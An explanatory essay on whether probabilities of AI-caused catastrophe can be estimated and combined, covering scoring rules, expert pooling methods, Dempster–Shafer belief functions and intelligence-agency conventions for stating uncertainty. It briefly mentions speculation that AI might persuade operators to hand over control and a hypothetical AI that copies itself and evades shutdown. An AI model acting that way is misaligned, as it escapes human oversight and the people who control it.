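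A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, by a tested model or by judgement. Past frequencies need a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the euro as of 2015, so a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave had to choose between failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

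A good model can make up for missing records, as it does for asteroids. Scientists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The nearest equivalent for AI is a group of studies that assume a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is far weaker than the physics of asteroids. Even if it were right, it would help predict when such a system will arrive, but not whether anyone could control it.

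Without frequencies or a model, forecasters have only their judgement. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote long explanations of their estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to contain the same kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

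People often trust a judgement they can't check because the person making it has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons not to do this with forecasts of extinction from AI. First, skill may not carry over from one subject to another. An excellent record on elections would not be a good reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. Second, nobody can score a forecast of extinction after the event. Third, ordinary scoring is very bad at catching people who exaggerate small risks.

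They show this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred falls below her floor, and she loses few points on it. With a floor of ε, her average loss per question is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade probabilities. The random variation in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N), so her loss can be distinguished from luck only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million questions for a 1% floor. Under the Brier score, also a standard rule, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion questions.

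These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally on all but the rarest events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would fall below the floor, so a test of only very unlikely events could expose her in about 1,000 questions. That is still several times the tournament's 172, and the test would show only how she handles rare events in general.

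The logarithmic rule penalizes the opposite mistake much more heavily. Someone who answers zero for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, partly for this reason, that published estimates are too high. Their other reasons are that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. They set aside reasons estimates might be too low, because high estimates are the ones people use to argue for restrictions.

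Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is about what officials might do with the number. In a cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance still counts as 8,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would put AI above every other priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the loss from being wrong is infinite. They fear that a government could decide to stop AI development based on a number that nobody can check.

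### Which replies succeed

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that unique events can be given probabilities, though critics often raise this point against them. They say only that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are unreliable now, and accept that better evidence could in theory change this.

A better version of the objection is that governments already rely on probabilities based on judgement for one-off events. When an intelligence agency judges whether a foreign leader will order an invasion, it has neither a long series of similar cases nor a tested model. This answers the claim that officials should ignore a probability unless it comes from records or a model. It is a weaker answer to the point about track records, because agencies make many such judgements and can later check how often they were right, which nobody can do for extinction.

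Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend short-run forecasts of AI milestones and AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. A government can learn from these forecasts whom to trust about the speed of AI progress, but little about whom to trust on extinction, since accuracy on the tournament's early questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

Milestone forecasts also need careful definitions. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the collective forecast of more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Kokotajlo's prediction about automated AI research has a date, which makes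 it more useful to a legislator than a p(doom), but someone would have to specify what counts as automating the whole process. His 50% forecast would also receive the same score whether or not the automation happens by the end of 2028, so the outcome would mainly help to judge people who had given much higher or lower probabilities.

The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor concerns their policy advice. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they describe as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

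A minister who rejects the £50 billion halt in the earlier example, even without stating a probability, acts as if the chance of catastrophe is below the 5% decision threshold or as if the halt would work less well than assumed in the example.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so a minister who lacks good evidence should leave developers alone. Many people would accept that rule for most new technologies, but it is still a bet. It turns out well if the risk is small and very badly if the risk is large, and a minister who adopts it has decided that she would rather restrict too little than too much. This undermines their confident rejection of restrictions, but not their criticism of the estimates.

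The comparison with Pascal's wager is only partly convincing. The prospect of an enormous loss justifies a measure only if the measure reduces the risk, so officials also need evidence that it works. If a halt in one country moved AI development to less careful companies elsewhere, it might raise the risk, and the size of the loss would then be a reason against the halt. The comparison is fair when someone counts an infinite loss or all future generations. Multiplying a 1% chance by eight billion lives is an ordinary calculation, and its main weakness is that nobody knows whether the 1% is right.

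Another reader of the essay raised a problem that it does not cover. A probability of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, so it can mislead anyone deciding whether to act. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it. The chance of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission. One can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody intervened, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Coxon tried to supply one with the phrase "on the current path", but he and a company executive could easily disagree about where that path leads, and a legislator would need to know what each assumed.

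### What governments can do without the number

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments address the risk with policies that fit a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops their broader view that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species.

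Their latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new non-profit research organisation, STABL. It sorts opinion about AI by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow such changes, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many heads of AI companies take the first seriously but not the second. Kapoor and colleagues think the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Defenders of existing professions and institutions tend to do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously.

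They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability. They plan to test for this regularly, hoping to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. This is the kind of short-run evidence they favoured in their 2024 essay.

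Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, with aligning AI models as only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. Their reason for emphasising it does not depend on a probability of extinction. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they argue that governments can't rely on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They also call for serious reform of institutions, such as finding faster ways to test new drugs.

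The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more concrete measures of this kind, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures against disease, and cybersecurity help for organisations that can't afford much of their own. Many of these would be useful even if AI were harmless, since diseases also arise naturally and criminals attacked computers before they had AI.

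A small change to the threshold formula shows when such side benefits make the disputed probability irrelevant. Let B be what a measure is worth for reasons that have nothing to do with an AI catastrophe. The measure is then worth its cost when

prL + B > C

If B is larger than C, the measure pays for itself even if p is zero. Suppose that cleaner air in schools costs £1 billion and prevents £1.2 billion of ordinary illness. LeCun, who puts p at effectively zero, and Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, should both support it. If it prevented only £0.8 billion of illness, the remaining £0.2 billion would have to come from reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the possible loss were £10 trillion and the measure would remove 0.1% of it, the threshold for p would be 2%, and the sceptics and the concerned group would disagree again.

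So a government can use this approach to get started, but not to decide how far to go once the ordinary benefits run out. Clean air and better cybersecurity would help against an engineered disease or a wave of hacking, but they would do much less against AI systems that humanity could no longer control, which was Coxon's main fear. One of Kokotajlo's two requests to the Senate, making AI companies more open about their safety incidents, would probably be worthwhile even if the risk is small, because it costs little and regulators could use the information for other purposes. The other, cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research from about half to, say, a tenth, would be far more expensive for the companies, and a senator could hardly vote on it without some view of how large the danger is.

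## Combining many estimates into one, and the Georgetown alternative

A minister who hears 20% from one group of experts and 0.12% from another, and settles on about 10%, has used a pooling rule, the ordinary average. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.7%. Neither figure adds information about AI. The rules make different assumptions about how the experts arrived at their estimates, so she needs to know those assumptions before she relies on the result.

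### One panel and three answers

Five experts on a hypothetical panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. They agree on a definition of catastrophe and a deadline, so none of the spread comes from the wording of the question.

The mean is (0.1 + 0.5 + 2 + 10 + 40) / 5 = 10.5%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. The geometric mean of odds uses the odds of the event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. The panel's odds are 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667. Their product is 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the fifth root of that is 0.0238, which converts back to a probability of 0.0238 / 1.0238 = 2.3%. Statisticians also call this rule logarithmic pooling, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

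The mean is about five times the other two because it adds up percentage points, and the most worried expert contributes 8 of the 10.5. The geometric mean works with ratios, so an expert who says 0.1% instead of 2% pulls the result down nearly as strongly as one who says 40% pulls it up. The table shows what happens when one expert changes her answer.

| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
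|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 18.5% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Middle answer rises from 2% to 8% | 11.7% | 8% | 3.1% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 10.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Lowest answer falls to exactly zero | 10.5% | 2% | 0% |

The last row describes a practical problem. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero, and even one zero would make the geometric mean for the whole tournament zero. Anyone who uses the rule has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of that number affects the answer.

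The median is a sensible choice when extreme answers are usually mistakes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares ways of combining thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments, and the median generally did better than the mean. But on AI risk, the expert with the extreme answer may have noticed something the others missed, and the median is the same however far her answer is from the middle.

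### What the rules assume about evidence

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question about Cambridge without saying which one, and the chance of a yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall chance of a yes is 55%.

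For the panel, this would mean that exactly one of the five experts has the right picture of how AI will develop, and each is equally likely to be right. This fits part of the real dispute, because the two groups in the 2023 experiment disagreed about whether the usual slowness of change or the fate of other species was the better guide to AI. A minister who thinks one of these pictures is right, but can't tell which, has a good reason to average. The most worried expert's large influence on the average is then appropriate, because there is a one in five chance that the danger is 40%.

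Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the mean as a fair procedure. It can give every member an equal say, and the group's answer on one event depends only on what the members think about that event, so nobody can change it by adding other questions. But they do not think the mean makes the best use of what the members know. They argue that the best method for that depends on whether the experts share all their information or each have their own.

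When everyone has the same information and differs only in how to interpret it, Dietrich and List favour the geometric mean, mainly because it has a property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it bears on the question, updating before pooling gives the same answer as pooling before updating. Suppose the panel learns that an AI system has copied itself and avoided shutdown. All five consider this four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, so each multiplies her odds of catastrophe by four. The mean rises from 10.5% to 22.7% if they update before pooling, but to 32.0% if an official pools the old answers and then updates the result. The geometric mean is 8.7% either way. The median also has this property on a single yes-or-no question, because updating does not change the order of the experts.

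With the mean, then, an official could influence the panel's answer by deciding when to release the news. The geometric mean has a different inconsistency. Suppose two experts both put the total risk at 10%. One attributes 9 points to AI escaping control and 1 to deliberate misuse, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 10%. Pooling each part separately gives about 3.1% for each, and the unrounded figures add up to only 6.1%. The mean gives 10% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that no formula can have both kinds of consistency, except one that copies a single expert's answers. It also cites statisticians who think this matters little, because a pooled number is not any one person's belief.

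According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), if experts start from the same probability and then see different evidence, the geometric mean of their estimates gives the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs. But when their evidence is independent, an average is too moderate. If five climate experts each reach 90% from their own independent data, the group has more evidence than any one member, so its answer should be above 90%.

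In that situation the right rule is to multiply the odds and correct for the probability that all the experts started from. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two experts with odds o₁ and o₂ and a shared starting probability π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

The last factor removes the starting odds once, because both experts' answers already include them. With five experts, the factor has to remove them four times. The panel's five answers then lead to very different results.

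| Shared starting probability | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 130 million |
| 10% | 0.005% |
| 2% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 42% |

A higher starting probability gives a lower result because it changes what each answer implies about the evidence. An expert who started at 50% and ended at 2% must have found strong evidence against a catastrophe, while one who started at 1% and ended at 2% found some evidence for it. AI experts have no agreed starting probability, and they have read many of the same papers, so multiplication is a poor way to combine their estimates.

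Tammet and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the wrong rule by simulating a gambler who bets on the pooled probabilities of two sources. If she averages when she should multiply, after ten rounds she typically has 54% of the wealth of a gambler who knows the true probabilities. If she multiplies when she should average, she has about 55%. With the geometric mean, she has 99% when averaging is right and 62% when multiplying is right, so it is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how the evidence overlaps. However, most of the probabilities in these simulations were moderate. For two sources, all three rules always give the same answer about whether an event is more likely than not, but they give different estimates of small risks. Those differences matter for a catastrophe that might justify expensive measures at a probability of 1%.

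### Pushing the estimate away from 50%

On most real panels, members share some evidence and hold some privately. Forecasters account for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled estimate further from 50%. They reason that each person gives a cautious answer because they know only part of the evidence, so the group's estimate can be more extreme. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the panel's odds of 0.0238 become 0.0037, and its estimate falls from 2.3% to 0.4%.

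Extremizing has a good record on ordinary questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested it on more than 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate of the methods they compared, and even without extremizing, the geometric mean was more accurate than the mean and the median. Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are similar. On 899 yes-or-no questions, with recent forecasts given more weight, the average squared error was 0.122 for the mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing reduced the last figure to 0.111, though with a power chosen after the answers were known.

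This record is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. One difficulty is that 50% may be the wrong value to push estimates away from. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* defines extremizing as a push away from a reference value, such as the probability that the forecasters all started from. On Metaculus, 36% of the questions had turned out to be yes, and using that figure as the reference reduced the error further, to 0.106. If the five AI experts had all started from 1%, the same power of 1.5 would raise their estimate from 2.3% to 3.5% instead of reducing it to 0.4%. A ministry would therefore have to know the experts' starting point just to know whether to raise or lower their estimate, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to work out that starting point.

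The usual scores could not settle the matter either, because errors about small risks barely change them. If the catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 3.5% has a squared error only about 0.001 larger than a forecast of 0.4%. The case for extremizing is also weaker if the experts have spent weeks reading and debating the same material, as they did in the 2023 experiment, because extremizing makes up for private evidence and they have less of it.

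### Weighting experts by their test scores

All the rules so far give the five experts equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who do well on test questions from their own field. Only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below her low value about once, above her high value about once, and in each of the two ranges between about nine times.

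Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If her four ranges contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers, her score is 0.62. If they contain five each, her score is about 0.0001. She was overconfident in that case, because half the answers lay outside a range that should have contained 90% of them. The analyst multiplies each expert's score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving uselessly wide ones. After dropping experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, the analyst uses the products as weights in a weighted average.

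In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that professionals had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. In 32 of them, panels that weighted experts by their performance on test questions beat panels that weighted them equally. This result overstates the benefit of weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the panels. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Expert judgments still need correcting, since fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation*.

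A panel could improve its predictions by asking experts for ranges, even without testing them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining experts' full ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 29% over averaging their middle values. Weighting the ranges by the experts' test performance raised the improvement to 58%.

Good forecasters tend to stay good. In the tournament data behind *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one season and her overall accuracy in the next averaged 0.70. The correlation with the accuracy of any single forecast was only 0.13, because chance plays a much larger part in one question than in many. An expert's p(doom) is a single forecast, so her track record is probably a weak guide to its accuracy.

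The scores can also be badly wrong when the test questions are related, as Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. If an unexpected recession lowers growth in ten countries, an economist who was surprised once appears to have made ten mistakes. In simulations with related questions, the standard method rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Test questions about AI benchmarks would have the same problem. The forecasters' errors on three such benchmarks in the 2022 tournament may all have come from underestimating how fast AI would improve.

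The model works best when the test questions resemble the real one, as they can for melting ice sheets, where scientists have past measurements. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can write test questions about a past one. Analysts could use questions about near-term AI progress instead, but in the tournament, accuracy on early questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk. The weights would still affect the result. If the invented panel's most worried expert did best on the test and received half the total weight, with the other four sharing the rest equally, the mean would rise from 10.5% to 21.6%. If the least worried expert did best, it would fall to 6.6%. A minister could learn something about catastrophe from either change only if experts who did better on the test also judged catastrophe risk better.

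### Belief and Plausibility

A minister cannot tell from any of these methods how much evidence lies behind the pooled number. Lohn proposed an alternative in a May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. As in his earlier example, each expert splits her judgement into a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance. The method comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory.

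Belief, in this technical sense, is the certainty in favour of a claim. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance, or everything except the certainty against the claim. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, which gives 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

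These two measures bring out what separates the sceptic and the concerned expert in the earlier example, whose probabilities are 250 times apart.

| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

They have the same Belief and differ only in Plausibility, so they would waste their time debating the evidence for catastrophe.

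But the 250-fold gap depends on Lohn's method of converting a triplet into a probability, which leaves out ignorance. Tammet and colleagues describe another established method, which divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Under that rule, the sceptic's triplet gives 25% and the concerned expert's gives 50%, only a factor of two apart. An analyst therefore can't work backwards from a stated probability without knowing how the expert handled her ignorance.

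### Two experts under two rules

Lohn shows how to combine triplets using the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide how to classify the remaining 85% and 80%. If the experts have no evidence against a catastrophe, the remainder is all ignorance. Only the case where both experts are ignorant then gives a catastrophe no support, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%.

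If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The analyst multiplies their numbers to find out where they agree:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a triplet of 0.03, 0.68 and 0.29, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining numbers by their sum, 0.71, so that they add up to one. This gives a triplet of 0.042, 0.958 and 0, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

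Lohn also tries a middle course, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
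| Experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

Two experts who nearly agreed have produced Beliefs that differ by a factor of ten, and the gap is even larger for the five-expert panel. If the remainders are all ignorance, the panel's combined Belief is 47%. If they are all certainty against, Dempster's rule gives about one in 130 million, the same result as multiplying the odds from a starting probability of 50%.

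That hidden starting point also explains why expert estimates of 15% and 20% can combine to give 4.2%, which is lower than either. The calculation assumes that both experts started at 50% and independently found evidence that lowered their estimates. If they had started at 5%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and the formula for independent evidence would give 46%.

Dempster's rule works worst when experts disagree strongly, which is when a government most needs help. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of catastrophe, another is 99% certain there will be none, and each admits 1% ignorance. The rule discards the 98% of the combined weight that conflicts and scales up the rest. It gives a Belief of 49.7% and a Plausibility of 50.3%, as if the two experts had established that the chance was almost exactly even. Yager's rule gives 1% and 99%, which reflects the disagreement much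 better. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule for discarding conflict in 1984. Tammet and colleagues find that the rule gives the right answer only when the two sources cannot both have decisive evidence.

Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, which gives the two 30%-reliable experts a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%. He says this version has external Bayesianity, which means that pooling the estimates and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. But he explains the term as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. An ordinary average passes the test he describes, in which two experts each combine with a third before combining with each other, yet it lacks external Bayesianity,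 as the invented panel showed.

Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that different techniques can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", and he accepts that triplets, like probabilities, are attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. Experts might be worse at giving triplets than probabilities because they have had less practice with them, or better if judging how reliable a source is is easier than judging whether its claim is true. Nobody has tested this for AI risk. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, and he would settle for policymakers asking not only for the probability of a catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

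Those questions are worth asking even if a ministry never combines the answers. The answers could reveal that the panel's expert who said 40% has little evidence on either side, or that the one who said 0.1% is relying on a specific argument that others could check. Publishing a Plausibility figure is riskier, because a newspaper would probably print the figure for a catastrophe without the figure for its absence. In the earlier example, a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.85% for the concerned expert, which sounds terrifying, but the absence of a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.95% by the same calculation.

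A panel can also choose not to combine its estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single rule suits every occasion, and they discuss reporting an interval as one alternative. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's view is "20% to 40%". For the invented panel, the interval would run from 0.1% to 40%. This shows the full range of disagreement, but the three experts in the middle have no influence on it, and one eccentric member could widen it almost at will.

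## How intelligence agencies report uncertainty and dissent

Intelligence agencies have worked on a similar problem since the early Cold War. They judge one-off events from incomplete evidence, they often disagree, and a president may have to act on their judgement within days. They seldom use a formula to combine their judgements. Instead, they have developed set phrases for likelihood, separate statements of confidence and conventions for recording dissent, mostly in response to their own failures.

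### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked in the CIA office that drafted the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had not noticed while working on the sentence together that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

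Kent and a colleague tried to prevent this by assigning numbers to phrases. They began with eleven phrases, decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. These ran from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take about 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Even Kent didn't keep to the table exactly. It put "probably not" at 30%, and he listed "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers explained "unlikely" as a one-in-four chance.

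Kent also wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. He hoped that readers who saw the bare word would start making contingency plans. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction from AI, extinction belongs in this category. But Kent recognized that readers stop paying attention when analysts list too many possibilities of little consequence.

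Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought such definitions gave language a false precision and many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but not on what "possible" meant. Kent gave up on an official table. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main publications in 1976, but according to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

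### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, as Washington debated military action against Iraq, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for an estimate of the country's weapons programmes. US intelligence agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, on that subject alone, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry. They finished the estimate by 1 October.

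In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They had high confidence about the chemical and biological weapons. They assigned moderate confidence to a single sentence claiming both that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, so readers could not tell which claim the agencies were less sure of. The National Intelligence University later noted that the agencies had not explained what their confidence levels meant.

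Several agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate, and a reader's chance of noticing depended on where the dissent appeared.

| Dissent | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Energy Department: Iraq's aluminium tubes are probably not for its nuclear programme | In brackets at the end of a bullet point |
| Air Force intelligence: Iraq is not developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | In a bullet point of its own |
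| State Department: no compelling case that Iraq has a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme | At the end of the key judgements, with a pointer in the opening paragraph |
| State Department: claims that Iraq is seeking uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | In an annex, on page 84 |

The dispute over the tubes mattered most. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and counted them as part of the "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Technical experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, yet the department still agreed that the programme was under way. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the experts' view, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and concluded that the case for a revived programme was inadequate. An official who counted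 agencies would have found only one that rejected the nuclear judgement, but could have learned by asking about the evidence that the government's own specialists disputed a central piece of it.

Members of the public had even less chance of learning this. On 4 October the CIA released *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which repeated the opening judgement almost word for word but left out "we judge" and the reference to the State Department's dissent. The agencies had judged in the classified version that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, but the public version stated as fact that Baghdad hid large portions of them. A copy printed by the Parliament of Australia marks the missing words. In January 2003 President Bush cited a British report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In July White House officials said he had not read the whole estimate.

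After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. State had been right to doubt the nuclear case, but it had not dissented on chemical and biological weapons, where the agencies were most confident and were wrong. When every agency makes the same mistake, there is no dissent to record, so readers get no warning.

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". It found that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers, and criticised "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

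Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published the same month, found a similar loss of caution between secret assessments and the government's public dossier of September 2002. The dossier did not make the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and its judgements went to the outer limits of what the evidence could support. Butler also learned that some readers drew careful distinctions between phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", while the drafters had no agreed glossary and were using ordinary English. Kent had encountered the same problem with the Yugoslavia estimate half a century earlier.

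### Directive 203 and the British yardstick

In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, turned this into a rule called Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes a table much like the one Kent had wanted. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issues a similar "probability yardstick".

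| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
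| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between neighbouring terms. It also puts an adjective in front of "possibility", which was the first thing Kent told analysts not to do.

Under the American directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which would have barred the sentence about Iraq's nuclear weapon. Analysts should explain what their confidence rests on and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change it. They should also point out significant disagreements between agencies. Following only some of these rules can still cause confusion. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines an estimate on Iran in which the agencies stated their confidence in a judgement but not how likely it was to be true.

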